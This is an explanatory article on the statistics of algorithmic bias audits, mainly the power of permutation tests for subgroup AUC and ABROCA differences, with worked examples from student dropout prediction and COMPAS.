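# Statistical power in bias audits of AI models: permutation tests for subgroup ROC differences and the sample sizes they need

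## What a bias audit compares and what statistical power means

A bias audit measures whether a predictive model works as well for one demographic group as for another. The auditor runs the model on people whose outcomes are already known and compares its accuracy between the groups. Because the auditor sees only a sample of people, often with few from the smaller group, chance accounts for part of any observed gap. Statistical power is the probability that an audit detects a gap of a given size when that gap exists. An audit with low power will usually find no gap, even when there is one.

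### The materials of an audit

A college might use a model to predict which first-year students will drop out. To audit it, someone needs the fully trained model, with its settings frozen, and a test set of past students whose data weren't used in training. Each student in the test set has a score (the number the model gives them, higher meaning more likely to drop out), a true outcome (dropped out or stayed) and a group label, such as low-income or not. The students who dropped out are called "positive" cases because dropping out is the outcome the model is meant to predict. The share of positives in a group is its base rate.

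Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019) audited five dropout models for online courses this way in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*. An audit doesn't require models to use the group label as an input, and none of these did. The auditor does need the label, so Gardner and colleagues had to infer each learner's gender from their name with software, and they excluded anyone whose name was ambiguous.

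To use the scores, the college has to pick a threshold and flag every student above it for some action, and the right threshold depends on the action. The college might send a reminder email to every student above 0.3, because emails cost almost nothing, but provide a personal tutor only to students above 0.8, because tutors are expensive. The auditor often doesn't know which action the college will take, which is the main reason to look at all thresholds together.

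### From ten scores to an ROC curve

Here are ten students, sorted by score. Five dropped out and five stayed. In each row, the threshold is that student's score, so the model flags this student and everyone higher up. The true positive rate is the share of the five dropouts that the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of the five stayers that it flags by mistake.

| Threshold | Student at that score | True positive rate | False positive rate |
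|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | dropped out | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | dropped out | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 0.78 | stayed | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.70 | dropped out | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.61 | dropped out | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.52 | stayed | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.44 | stayed | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.35 | dropped out | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.22 | stayed | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.10 | stayed | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It runs in steps from the bottom left corner to the top right, with one step up for each dropout and one step right for each stayer. A better model has a curve that rises earlier.

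The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarizes the curve in one number. It equals the chance that a random dropout scores above a random stayer, so it can be calculated by counting pairs. Five dropouts and five stayers make 25 pairs, and the model ranks a pair correctly when the dropout has the higher score. The stayer at 0.78 scores below two dropouts, the stayers at 0.52 and 0.44 score below four each, and the last two score below all five. The model therefore ranks 2 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 20 of the 25 pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.80. Measuring the area gives the same answer, since the curve covers five columns, each 0.2 wide, with heights of 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0. Uninformative scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

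An auditor draws one ROC curve for each group. The simplest comparison is the AUC difference, one group's AUC minus the other's. Each AUC measures how well the model ranks students within one group, so unequal base rates don't by themselves create an AUC difference. *Beyond “Biased or Not”* (Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi, 2026) analyses real dropout data in which about 30% of the women and 56% of the men had dropped out. A model might properly give the men higher scores overall. The AUC difference measures whether the model separates dropouts from other students as well among the women as among the men.

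### Sampling error and the two ways to be wrong

Ten students are too few to judge the model. Replacing the dropout who scored 0.35 with another dropout from the same college could change the AUC to anywhere from 0.72 to 0.92, depending on the new student's score, even though the model is the same. Sampling error is the difference between a figure measured on the test set and its value in the whole population of students the model is meant for.

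A chance difference between groups can easily look like bias. Choi and colleagues simulated a model that was equally good for two groups, each with a true AUC of 0.6 and 40% positives, and put only 10 of the 1,000 students in the smaller group. Over 100 repeats, the middle 90% of the AUC differences ran from −0.232 to 0.286. An auditor who drew one of those samples and reported only the AUC difference could have wrongly concluded that the model was seriously biased, in either direction.

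Suppose the college runs a larger audit, with 120 low-income students and 120 others, and half of each group dropped out. The AUC is 0.75 for the low-income students and 0.80 for the others, a difference of 0.05. By the usual approximation, the standard error of that difference (roughly, how far it typically strays from the true gap) is about 0.06, which is larger than the difference itself.

The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is nothing to find: the model ranks both groups equally well, and the 0.05 is luck. A statistical test either rejects this assumption or fails to, and Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, sets out the two possible mistakes for bias audits. A false positive is a verdict of bias on a model that has none. A false negative is a clean verdict on a biased model. (Unfortunately the ROC curve has false positives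 too, and those are individual students whom the model flags wrongly. An audit's false positive is a wrong verdict on the model.)

After a false negative, the college goes on using a model that is worse at spotting which low-income students need help. After a false positive, it may try to correct a sound model. Choi and colleagues warn that if a noisy sample makes the model look biased against the majority, the correction can introduce a bias against the minority.

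### p-values, confidence intervals and power

The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the calculation's other assumptions were true. For the college it is about 0.4, which means that if the model ranked both groups equally well, about 40% of audits this size would show a gap of 0.05 or more in either direction. By convention, auditors call a gap "significant" when p is below 0.05, which limits false positives to 5% of audits of unbiased models.

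P-values are often misread. The 0.4 does not mean there is a 40% chance that the model is fair, because the calculation assumes that it is. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list 25 such misreadings and stress the clause about "everything else assumed". A small p-value can mean that the null hypothesis is false, but it can also mean that the students weren't a random sample, or that the auditor checked a dozen groups and reported only the one that stood out.

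The auditor can use the same method to build a confidence interval, by testing every possible gap instead of only zero and keeping those that the test doesn't reject at the 5% level. For the college, this 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.17. If auditors repeated the procedure many times and its assumptions held, 95% of their intervals would contain the true gap. Choi and colleagues recommend intervals over p-values for bias audits because intervals show the uncertainty. That seems right, but people can still misread intervals. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to professional statisticians. Intervals reduced some of the misreadings, but error rates stayed high.

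Power is the long-run frequency with which a test detects a gap of a particular size when that gap exists, or one minus the probability of a false negative. An auditor can calculate it before collecting any data. The concept comes from Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who, as Lytsy and colleagues recount, wanted a decision rule that keeps errors under control over many repetitions. Ronald Fisher instead treated the p-value as a measure of evidence in the case at hand.

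If the true gap at the college is 0.05, an audit with 120 students in each group will reach significance, and so detect the gap, about 13 times in 100. With 11,000 students in each group, the audit would almost never miss it.

Even at the customary target of 80% power, studies of the same effect often disagree. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two independent studies of a real effect each have 80% power, both will find it 64% of the time, and exactly one will find it 32% of the time. Two independent audits of the same biased model, each with this power, would therefore reach opposite conclusions about a third of the time, even if neither auditor made a mistake.

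### Why "no significant gap" has two readings

The college's audit found no significant gap. The model may rank both groups about equally well, or it may rank low-income students worse and 240 students were too few to detect the difference.

Suppose a second college audits its own model on 11,000 students per group and finds an AUC difference of 0.005 with a standard error of 0.006. Its p-value is also about 0.4, because the p-value here depends on the gap divided by its standard error, and that ratio is the same for both colleges (0.05/0.06 = 0.005/0.006). Both can therefore report "no significant difference in AUC between the groups (p = 0.4)", which doesn't show how large a gap each audit can rule out. The second college's interval runs from −0.007 to 0.017, so it has good grounds to dismiss any gap above 0.02, while the first college can't dismiss a gap of 0.15.

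Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, written for biologists, estimates that around half of research papers wrongly report a non-significant result as no effect. Bias auditors make the same mistake, sometimes without running a test. Choi and colleagues cite a 2024 audit by Zambrano and colleagues, who concluded that their models showed no particular bias because the largest AUC difference among the groups they compared was 0.033. In Choi and colleagues' own dropout data, the AUC was 0.722 for women and 0.69 for men. That difference of 0.032 had a 95% interval from −0.004 to 0.069, so it is compatible both with no gap and with a gap of nearly 0.07. (Their model predicted graduation instead of dropout, but reversing both the labels and the scores leaves the AUC unchanged.)

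In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of null result for four models that predict whether a student will get the next exercise right. On data from the mathematics platform Eedi, they describe the gender gap as null or negligible. The test set had 9,291 female and 8,702 male students, so this is decent evidence that any gender gap is tiny. They also describe the disability gap as null on data from the Open University, but the evidence there is much weaker because the smaller group had 327 students, with about seven predictions each. They report the group sizes and give confidence intervals for their main comparisons. A few months earlier, Choi and colleagues knew of no bias audit that reported intervals at all.

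One of the four models showed a significant gender gap on Eedi (p = 0.010), but the gap was only 0.004. With that many students, a test can detect almost any difference, and the p-value does not measure whether a difference of that size matters.

### Where the ROC-based tests come from

Medical statisticians developed tests for comparing ROC curves decades ago, to compare diagnostic methods. Many bias audits in education now use a much newer measure, ABROCA, which is the absolute area between two ROC curves and comes from research on predicting student success. Gardner and colleagues proposed it because they worried that a plain AUC difference can hide a gap when the curves cross. They rebuilt five published dropout models and ran them on 44 online courses, with about 1.1 million students in the test data. They left ABROCA's standard errors and significance tests to future work.

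Statisticians already had tests for a difference between two AUCs, but for years researchers reported ABROCA values with no accepted way to tell a real difference from chance. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers and Baker, 2025), posted in November 2024, simulated the values that chance alone produces. With 100 test cases and no true gap, the median ABROCA was 0.08. In 2025, Borchers presented a permutation test, which reshuffles the group labels to estimate how large a gap chance produces, and the first power calculations for it. Even with 1,000 test cases, split evenly between the groups and between the outcomes, the test reached 80% power only for true AUC differences of 0.1 or more.

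## Choosing which gap to test

A permutation test needs a single number that measures the gap between two groups. An auditor can use the difference in error rates at one threshold, the difference in AUC, or the area between the two ROC curves, which is called ABROCA. The choice matters because a model can have a large gap on one measure and none on another. Chance also inflates ABROCA in a way that it doesn't inflate a plain difference in error rates or AUC.

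### A rate gap at one threshold

Suppose the college has only one use for its dropout model: every student who scores above 0.8 gets a tutor. Then the audit only needs to look at who lands above 0.8. For a threshold t, the false positive rate gap is

FPR gap = (share of group A's stayers scoring above t) − (share of group B's stayers scoring above t)

and the true positive rate gap is the same subtraction with dropouts in place of stayers. A model with both gaps at zero satisfies "equalized odds", a common fairness standard. Auditors often report the larger of the two gaps, ignoring its sign, as the equalized odds difference.

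Which rate to test depends on how the action taken on a prediction affects people. If a college gives a tutor to a student who doesn't need one, it spends money but does the student no harm. A student whose dropout the model fails to predict goes without help, so the college should care most about the true positive rate. The false positive rate matters much more when a judge uses a risk score to decide whom to detain.

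Rate gaps are easy to explain but sensitive to base rates. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a group can have a higher false positive rate because it faces a lower threshold, or only because its base rate is higher.

For example, suppose a model gives students only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2, and both are accurate in both groups. Of the students with the high score, 80% drop out, and of those with the low score, 20% do. In group X, 70 of 100 students get the high score, and in group Y, 30 of 100 do. Group X has 38 stayers (students who don't drop out), of whom 14 have the high score, so at a threshold of 0.5 its false positive rate is 37%. Group Y has 62 stayers, of whom 6 have the high score, so its rate is 10%, which is 27 points lower. The model does flag X's stayers more often, but this gap isn't evidence that it predicts less accurately for X, because both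 groups have an AUC of 0.77.

The other drawback is that an auditor can't infer the rate gap at a threshold of 0.3, where the college might send its reminder emails, from the gap at 0.8. Gardner and colleagues rejected equalized odds for student models largely on these grounds. Testing at a single threshold doesn't reduce the sample size needed, either. With 60 stayers in each group and false positive rates near 20%, the standard error of the gap is about 0.07, slightly larger than the 0.06 for the AUC difference in an audit of the same size.

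### The AUC difference

Written as a formula, the AUC difference keeps its sign:

AUC difference = P(a dropout in A outscores a stayer in A) − P(a dropout in B outscores a stayer in B)

where ties count as half. It suits a score that people will use at several thresholds, or at one that nobody has chosen yet. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, picked it for auditing language models for this reason, because many commercial models return a continuous score and leave the threshold to the customer. When they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini score about 50,000 biographies for the person's profession, the AUC difference between groups was roughly 0.02 to 0.045.

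The dispute over the COMPAS tool, one of the best-known about algorithmic bias, was partly about which gap to measure. COMPAS estimates whether a defendant in the United States will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica alleged bias because the true and false positive rates differed by race. The tool's maker, then called Northpointe, replied in part that the AUCs were about equal. Both sets of figures can be correct, as groups X and Y show.

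Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, trained their own model on COMPAS records of 6,167 people and found a gap between racial groups that comparing AUCs can't detect. The model's AUC was 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants, so by this measure it worked slightly better for Black defendants. But when they compared Black defendants who did not reoffend with white defendants who reoffended violently, the model ranked the Black defendant as safer in only 60% of pairs. With the races swapped, it ranked the white defendant as safer in 81% of pairs.

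The AUC difference misses this because each AUC compares people only with others in their own group. If the college added 0.1 to every low-income student's score, neither group's ROC curve would change, so the AUC difference and ABROCA would stay the same. But if the college has 50 tutors to share among all its students, the added 0.1 could change who gets one. For a shared queue like this, Kallus and Zhou's cross-group comparison is the better gap to test.

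### Crossing curves and ABROCA

Even when AUCs are computed within each group, equal AUCs don't guarantee equal error rates at a given threshold. Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020) point out in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* that equal area guarantees only that two smooth ROC curves meet somewhere between their ends. In their example, a bank's credit score has equal AUCs for two groups, but at a threshold of 0.85 the bank rejects 30% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 60% in the other. These rates are equal only at a threshold of 0.72, where the bank would also lend to about a quarter of the people who won't repay, which it may not be able to afford.

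Gardner and colleagues designed ABROCA for such cases. Write A(x) for group A's true positive rate when its false positive rate is x, and B(x) for group B's. Then the two measures are

AUC difference = ∫₀¹ [A(x) − B(x)] dx

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |A(x) − B(x)| dx

and they differ only in the absolute value.

For example, two groups could have ROC curves made of straight lines. Group A's runs from (0, 0) through (0.2, 0.6) to (1, 1), and group B's runs from (0, 0) through (0.4, 0.8) to (1, 1).

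| False positive rate | Group A's true positive rate | Group B's true positive rate | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The area under A's curve is 0.06 up to the corner and 0.64 after it, and the area under B's is 0.16 and 0.54, so both AUCs are 0.70 and their difference is zero. But the curves cross at a false positive rate of one third. To the left of the crossing, A's curve is higher, and the gap between the curves is a triangle with a base of 1/3 and a height of 0.2. To the right, B's curve is higher, and the gap is a triangle with a base of 2/3 and a height of 0.1. Each triangle has an area of about 0.033. These areas cancel in the AUC difference, but ABROCA adds them, which gives about 0.067.

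The two triangles represent different problems for the college. If it can tolerate false alarms for only 20% of the students who stay, the model finds 60% of group A's dropouts and 40% of group B's. If it can tolerate false alarms for 40%, the model finds 70% of group A's dropouts and 80% of group B's.

The same picture shows why ABROCA can never be smaller than the absolute AUC difference. Call the total area where A's curve is higher P, and the total area where B's is higher N. The AUC difference is P − N and ABROCA is P + N, so ABROCA exceeds the absolute AUC difference by exactly twice the smaller of the two areas. If the curves never cross, the smaller area is zero and the two measures agree. (There is also a ceiling. When both curves stay above the diagonal, ABROCA can't exceed 0.5. Gardner and colleagues give its practical range as 0.5 to 1, which must be a slip, since their own values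 run from 0.013 to 0.043 on one business course.)

ABROCA compares the groups at equal false positive rates, which may require a different threshold for each group. Gardner and colleagues' description of it as a total over all thresholds therefore needs some care. In the worked example, a single threshold could put group A at its corner (0.2, 0.6) and group B at its corner (0.4, 0.8). Group B's false positive and true positive rates would then both be 20 percentage points higher, but you couldn't tell this from the two curves. So ABROCA doesn't summarize the rate gaps that result when the college applies one threshold to everyone.

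Verger, Lallé and colleagues (2023) found this problem in *Is Your Model “MADD”?*, which tested models that predict who will pass a course at the Open University. They compared students from poorer and richer areas. A logistic regression had an ABROCA of only 0.03, among the lowest of the four models, yet it gave the two groups almost entirely different scores. Their own measure adds up the differences between the groups' score histograms and runs from 0 to 2. It was 1.85 for the logistic regression and 0.85 for a decision tree with the same ABROCA. They rightly conclude that a low ABROCA doesn't guarantee fair behaviour, but a value of 1.85 doesn't prove unfairness either. Their measure ignores who actually passed, so an accurate model will also get a high value if the groups pass at different rates.

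### The three gaps on the same models

Dang and colleagues calculated all three gaps for their four models on real data, so their results can help show how much the choice matters. On Eedi they compared students eligible for free school meals, a British marker of poverty, with the rest. On the Open University data they compared women with men. They set the threshold for the rate gap at 0.5.

| Comparison | Model | Equalized odds difference | AUC difference | ABROCA |
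|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free school meals | DKT | 0.090 | −0.018 | 0.018 |
| Free school meals | DKVMN | 0.092 | −0.018 | 0.018 |
| Free school meals | SAKT | 0.090 | −0.018 | 0.018 |
| Free school meals | AKT | 0.089 | −0.023 | 0.023 |
| Gender | DKT | 0.010 | −0.018 | 0.018 |
| Gender | DKVMN | 0.008 | −0.018 | 0.018 |
| Gender | SAKT | 0.017 | −0.015 | 0.015 |
| Gender | AKT | 0.016 | −0.018 | 0.019 |

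For free school meals, the rate gap is four or five times the AUC difference. Unequal base rates probably account for some of that, since the poorer students got 53% of their answers right and the others 60%. For gender, the rate gap is mostly smaller than the AUC difference. The two measures also rank the models differently. AKT has the largest AUC difference for free school meals but, narrowly, the smallest rate gap, and SAKT has the smallest AUC difference for gender but the largest rate gap.

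ABROCA matches the absolute AUC difference to three decimals in seven of the eight rows. In those rows, the smaller of the two areas between the curves must be close to zero, so the curves hardly cross, and ABROCA gives only the size of the AUC difference, without its sign.

That is only one study, and Gardner and colleagues report that ROC curves often cross in their online courses. In their business course, the curves for men and women crossed at four points. But they had no way to tell whether those crossings came from the model or from the sample, and sampling error tends to produce crossings.

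### What chance does to ABROCA

Borchers and Baker measured this by simulating audits in which they set each group's true AUC. They drew scores for the negative cases from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for the positive cases from the same distribution shifted upwards. The size of the shift determines the AUC. A shift of about 1.19 gives an AUC of 0.8, which was the majority group's true AUC in every setting. They pooled the two groups, fitted a logistic regression to 80% of the data with the score as its only input, and calculated ABROCA on the other 20%. They ran each setting 1,000 times.

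A logistic regression with one input keeps the cases in the same order as long as its slope has the right sign, and the ROC curve depends only on that order. The training step therefore makes almost no difference, and nearly all the variation comes from which cases happen to be in the test set.

In the first experiment the other group also had a true AUC of 0.8, so the two true curves were identical and the true ABROCA was zero. Each group had half the cases, and half the cases were positive. The median ABROCA of 0.08 at 100 test cases comes from this experiment. With 500 cases the median was 0.04, and with 1,000 it was 0.03. The median shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, as sampling error usually does. If that continues, bringing it down to 0.01 would take roughly 6,000 to 9,000 test cases.

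The crossing curves above have a true ABROCA of 0.067. They represent a model for which the share of dropouts found is 20 percentage points lower in one group than in the other, in the range where the college assigns tutors. With only 100 test cases, an auditor would typically measure an ABROCA higher than 0.067 even for a model with no gap.

Chance produces similar values on real data. Dang and colleagues broke their free school meals audit of AKT down by mathematical skill, which left a median of 880 answers per skill in the smaller group. When they shuffled the group labels, the median ABROCA was 0.018. Three of their models had the same ABROCA on the full Eedi test set, where it was statistically significant because the set had more than a million answers. An auditor therefore can't interpret an ABROCA of 0.018 without knowing how many cases it is based on.

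ABROCA is inflated because it takes the absolute value of the gap between the two ROC curves. Suppose the true curves are identical. Sampling noise still makes the observed curves differ and cross each other. In the AUC difference, the stretches where A is higher tend to cancel those where B is higher, so the average over many samples is about zero. ABROCA counts every stretch as positive, so the gaps add up instead of cancelling. Its values therefore can't fall below zero, mostly lie well above it, and have a longer tail on the high side. Borchers and Baker measured this skew as the mean minus the median, which was 0.01 at 100 test cases and 0.003 at 1,000.

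This distortion mostly disappears when the true gap is large, because sampling noise rarely brings two well-separated curves together. With true AUCs of 0.8 and 0.6, the median ABROCA settled at 0.2, the true difference, and the distribution had little or no skew. The distortion is therefore worst for small gaps, which are already the hardest for auditors to judge.

It also makes ordinary confidence intervals misleading. At 100 cases with no true gap, the middle 95% of Borchers and Baker's values began at 0.03, so someone who read that range as an ordinary confidence interval would be confident that a fair model was biased. Dang and colleagues used the bootstrap, which redraws students from the test set with replacement and recalculates the gap each time. For students from deprived areas, one of their models had an ABROCA of 0.004 but a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.016, which doesn't contain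 the estimate. Redrawing the students adds more noise, and noise pushes ABROCA up. Dang and colleagues rightly base their claims about whether a gap exists on permutation tests instead.

### No standard distribution fits

If ABROCA followed a known distribution when there is no gap, an auditor could look up the cut-off for significance, as with the AUC difference. To check whether it does, Borchers simulated ABROCA values for equally accurate groups, once with balanced data and once with a 90% to 10% split in both the groups and the outcomes. He compared the values with the normal, t, F and Weibull distributions, the last of which statisticians often use for data with a long upper tail.

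None of the distributions fitted. The Weibull came closest, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest distance between two cumulative distributions, still rejected it. A statistician might not worry much about that rejection alone, because with thousands of simulated values the test will reject even a very good approximation.

Borchers found the more serious problem when he plotted the simulated values against those of the Weibull distribution. They differed at both extremes, whether the data were balanced or unbalanced. The cut-off for a 5% test lies at the upper extreme, because it is the value that only one unbiased audit in 20 exceeds. He therefore proposed the permutation test, which needs no standard distribution.

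The AUC difference has a much simpler distribution. The paper on *pROC*, a package for the statistics language R, describes a test that divides the difference by its standard deviation over 2,000 bootstrap samples. The result approximately follows a normal distribution, so the p-value comes from a standard table. The package also includes tests that compare the shapes of two curves, one of which works for curves from two separate groups of people.

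### Where ABROCA is most useful, it is least reliable

ABROCA adds information beyond the AUC difference only when the ROC curves cross. But curves are most likely to cross by chance when the AUCs are close together, which is also when ABROCA is most inflated and skewed. Borchers and Baker call this a "conundrum". An auditor who finds equal AUCs and a sizeable ABROCA may have found the hidden bias that the measure was designed to detect, or the result may just be due to a small sample.

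Their simulation contained no true crossings, so it can't show how often ABROCA would detect one. When scores are normal with equal spread, a higher AUC means a higher curve everywhere, so the true curves either coincided or stayed apart. Borchers's power calculations use the same method. Both studies therefore cover cases where the AUC difference would have been enough, and the case for using ABROCA when the true curves cross remains largely untested.

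Even when two groups' ROC curves really do cross, the model may not be at fault. Scores for groups X and Y were equally accurate, and the groups have equal AUCs. Their ABROCA is still about 0.11, because their different mixes of high and low scores make the two curves bend in different places.

ABROCA also has no sign, so it can't tell an auditor which group the model predicts worse. Gardner and colleagues wanted an unsigned measure because they also count it as unfair when a model works better for the minority. But a college that has to fix a gap needs to know its direction. In Dang and colleagues' audit of AKT on Eedi, the ABROCA was 0.023 for students on free school meals and 0.017 for children under 13. Only the separate AUCs show that the model predicted the first group worse than its comparison group and the second group better.

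### Matching the gap to the decision

If the college has decided to give tutors to everyone who scores above 0.8, it should test the true positive rate gap at 0.8. If it hasn't chosen a threshold, the AUC difference is the better default because its sign shows which group has the lower AUC, its chance distribution is well understood, and a plot of both ROC curves will show any large crossing. ABROCA makes sense as the main test when the auditor has a reason to expect a crossing and has thousands of test cases.

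A college that knows roughly where its threshold will be can compare the curves over just that part of the range. Gardner and colleagues note that an auditor can calculate ABROCA over part of the range by changing the limits of the integral, and Vogel and colleagues advise a bank to check fairness at several points across the range it will use. In the worked example, suppose the college will never accept false alarms for more than a third of stayers. The curves don't cross over that range, so the auditor can drop the absolute value and compare the areas under them directly. The difference is 0.033 in group A's favour, and the bootstrap test in *pROC* handles partial areas.

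The auditor should choose which gap to test before seeing the results, because calculating all three and reporting the largest makes a false positive more likely.

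## Running the permutation test

A permutation test shows how large a gap chance alone produces in the auditor's data. The auditor repeatedly shuffles the group labels at random and recalculates the gap each time. Any gap between the shuffled groups is due to chance, so if the real gap is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation for it. The method works with any measure of the gap, but its basic version can give misleading results when the groups differ in ways that aren't bias, such as their base rates.

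### Shuffling the labels

The scores and outcomes stay fixed, so the auditor doesn't need to run the model again. The steps are:

1. Calculate the gap with the real labels, ignoring its sign so that a gap in either direction counts.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the students, keeping the group sizes the same.
3. Recalculate the gap with the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count the shuffles whose gap is at least as large as the real one.
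5. Calculate p = (1 + that count) / (1 + number of shuffles).

Suppose that four of the ten students whose scores ran from 0.92 to 0.10 are low-income: two dropouts, who scored 0.92 and 0.35, and two stayers, who scored 0.78 and 0.44. The model ranks the other six students perfectly, for an AUC of 1, but it ranks only two of the four low-income dropout-stayer pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.5. The AUC difference of 0.5 looks very bad.

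With only ten students, an auditor can list every shuffle instead of drawing them at random. If each shuffle gives the low-income label to two dropouts and two stayers, there are 10 × 10 = 100 possibilities. Thirteen of them have an AUC difference of at least 0.5 in either direction, so p = 0.13. The difference isn't significant, even though the model ranks one group perfectly and the other no better than chance.

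The 13 include the real labelling, which is one of the 100. When the auditor draws shuffles at random, adding 1 to the top and bottom of the fraction counts the real labelling in the same way. *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* gives this formula for comparing models and credits it to the statisticians Davison and Hinkley. Without the added 1, p can come out as zero, which is wrong because the real labelling is always one of the arrangements that chance could have produced.

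Some methods omit it. Borchers defines p for his ABROCA test as the share of shuffles whose value exceeds the observed one. That definition also excludes ties, so it would count only 5 of the 13 shuffles above. With hundreds of students and finely graded scores, neither omission matters much.

With 200 shuffles, the smallest p-value the formula can give is 1/201, or about 0.005, even if the true p-value is one in a billion. An auditor who tests many groups needs more shuffles, because correcting for multiple tests requires smaller p-values.

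The number of shuffles also limits the precision of the p-value, which is an estimated proportion with a standard error of roughly √(p(1 − p)/number of shuffles). Near p = 0.05, the standard error is 0.015 with 200 shuffles, so two auditors with the same data could easily get 0.035 and 0.065. With 10,000 shuffles it is 0.002. Extra shuffles take only computing time, but they don't make up for having too few students.

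### The sharp null and the weak null

Shuffling the group labels tests the sharp null, the hypothesis that the two groups' data come from the same distribution. Under this hypothesis, low-income students drop out as often as the others, and the model's scores follow the same pattern in both groups. Every shuffle is then as likely as the real labelling. The test is therefore exact, meaning that at the 5% level it wrongly rejects the sharp null at most 5% of the time, however small the sample.

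But an auditor usually cares about the weak null, which is only that the chosen measure, such as AUC, is equal in the two groups. Unequal dropout rates don't by themselves create an AUC difference, but shuffling evens them out along with all other differences between the groups, so the shuffled groups no longer resemble the real ones.

DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) gave the first full treatment of this problem for fairness audits in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*. They simulated a classifier with two groups of 200 cases and a base rate of 80% in group A and 20% in group B. The classifier correctly classified 90% of the positives and 90% of the negatives in both groups, so the true gap in the false negative rate, the share of positives that the model misses, was zero. A 5% test for that gap should have rejected in 5% of the 10,000 simulations, but the plain permutation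 test rejected in 12.2%.

A short calculation shows why. Group A has about 160 positives and group B about 40, so the standard error of the gap is

√(0.1 × 0.9/160 + 0.1 × 0.9/40) = 0.053

Shuffling shares the positives out evenly, about 100 to each group, which makes the standard error

√(0.1 × 0.9/100 + 0.1 × 0.9/100) = 0.042

The auditor is therefore comparing the real gap with shuffled gaps that vary too little. The 5% cut-off is about 1.96 × 0.042 = 0.083, and a chance gap with a standard error of 0.053 will exceed that about 12% of the time. The AUC difference has the same problem, because the precision of an AUC also depends on how many positives and negatives the group has.

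The error can also go the other way. Suppose 900 students have a base rate of 10% and 100 have a base rate of 90%, so that each group has 90 dropouts. Shuffling leaves the large group with about 162 dropouts and the small one with about 18, and the shuffled gaps vary too much. If the model misses 10% of dropouts, a gap must be about 0.15 to reach significance, when 0.09 should be enough. These base rates are extreme, but this error is easy to overlook because it produces only a nonsignificant result.

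DiCiccio and colleagues found both errors in FairTest, the only earlier tool they knew of that tested fairness statistically. FairTest checks whether a model's errors are correlated with an attribute such as age. In one simulation, the true correlation was zero but the model's errors were far more spread out at low values of the attribute, and FairTest's permutation test rejected 75% of the time. In another, the model's errors did depend on the attribute, but the test rejected only 1% of the time, less often than a test that rejects at random 5% of the time.

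### Shuffling within each outcome

A simple fix is to shuffle the group labels among the dropouts and, separately, among the stayers. Each group then keeps the same number of dropouts and stayers in every shuffle, as in the example with ten students. In DiCiccio and colleagues' simulation, group A would always have about 160 positives and group B 40, so the shuffled gaps would vary by the right amount.

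This version is exact even when base rates differ, provided that dropouts' scores have the same distribution in both groups and so do stayers' scores. It takes almost no extra effort, so an audit with one score per person should use it by default.

The permutation test can still lose power if the model gives one group higher scores overall. In an extreme case, two groups of equal size each have an AUC of 0.80, but every low-income student scores above every other student. After shuffling, half of the dropout-stayer pairs within each group contain students from different original groups. The model ranks these pairs correctly only when the dropout is the low-income student, which is half the time, so the AUC of the shuffled groups drops to about 0.65. With normally distributed scores, the shuffled AUC differences then vary about 25% more than they should, which makes a real difference harder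 to detect.

### Studentizing the AUC difference

The more general fix is to studentize the gap, which means dividing it by an estimate of its standard error. For the AUC difference, this estimate usually comes from a method that DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson introduced in 1988, in their paper *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution.

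For each dropout in a group, calculate the share of the group's stayers whom that dropout outscores. For the ten students together, these shares are 1, 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. For each stayer, calculate the share of dropouts who score higher, which gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1. Both lists average 0.80, which is the AUC. The variance of the AUC is then

V = (variance of the dropouts' shares)/(number of dropouts) + (variance of the stayers' shares)/(number of stayers)

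Each list has a variance of 0.06, so V = 0.06/5 + 0.06/5 = 0.024, and the standard error is about 0.15. The studentized statistic for groups A and B is

z = (AUC of A − AUC of B) / √(V of A + V of B)

The auditor calculates z for the real labels and again for every shuffle, recalculating V each time. The p-value is (1 + number of shuffles in which z is at least as far from zero as the real z) / (1 + number of shuffles). In the college's audit of 240 students, the difference of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.06, so z is about 0.8, and roughly 40% of shuffles will give a z at least that far from zero.

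Studentizing works because, in large samples, z is close to a standard normal distribution both for the shuffled groups and for the real groups when their AUCs are equal, even if the real groups differ in other ways. DiCiccio and colleagues prove this for the AUC difference and for the false negative rate. The test remains exact under the sharp null and becomes approximately correct under the weak null. In their simulation, studentizing cut false positives from 12.2% to 4.9%.

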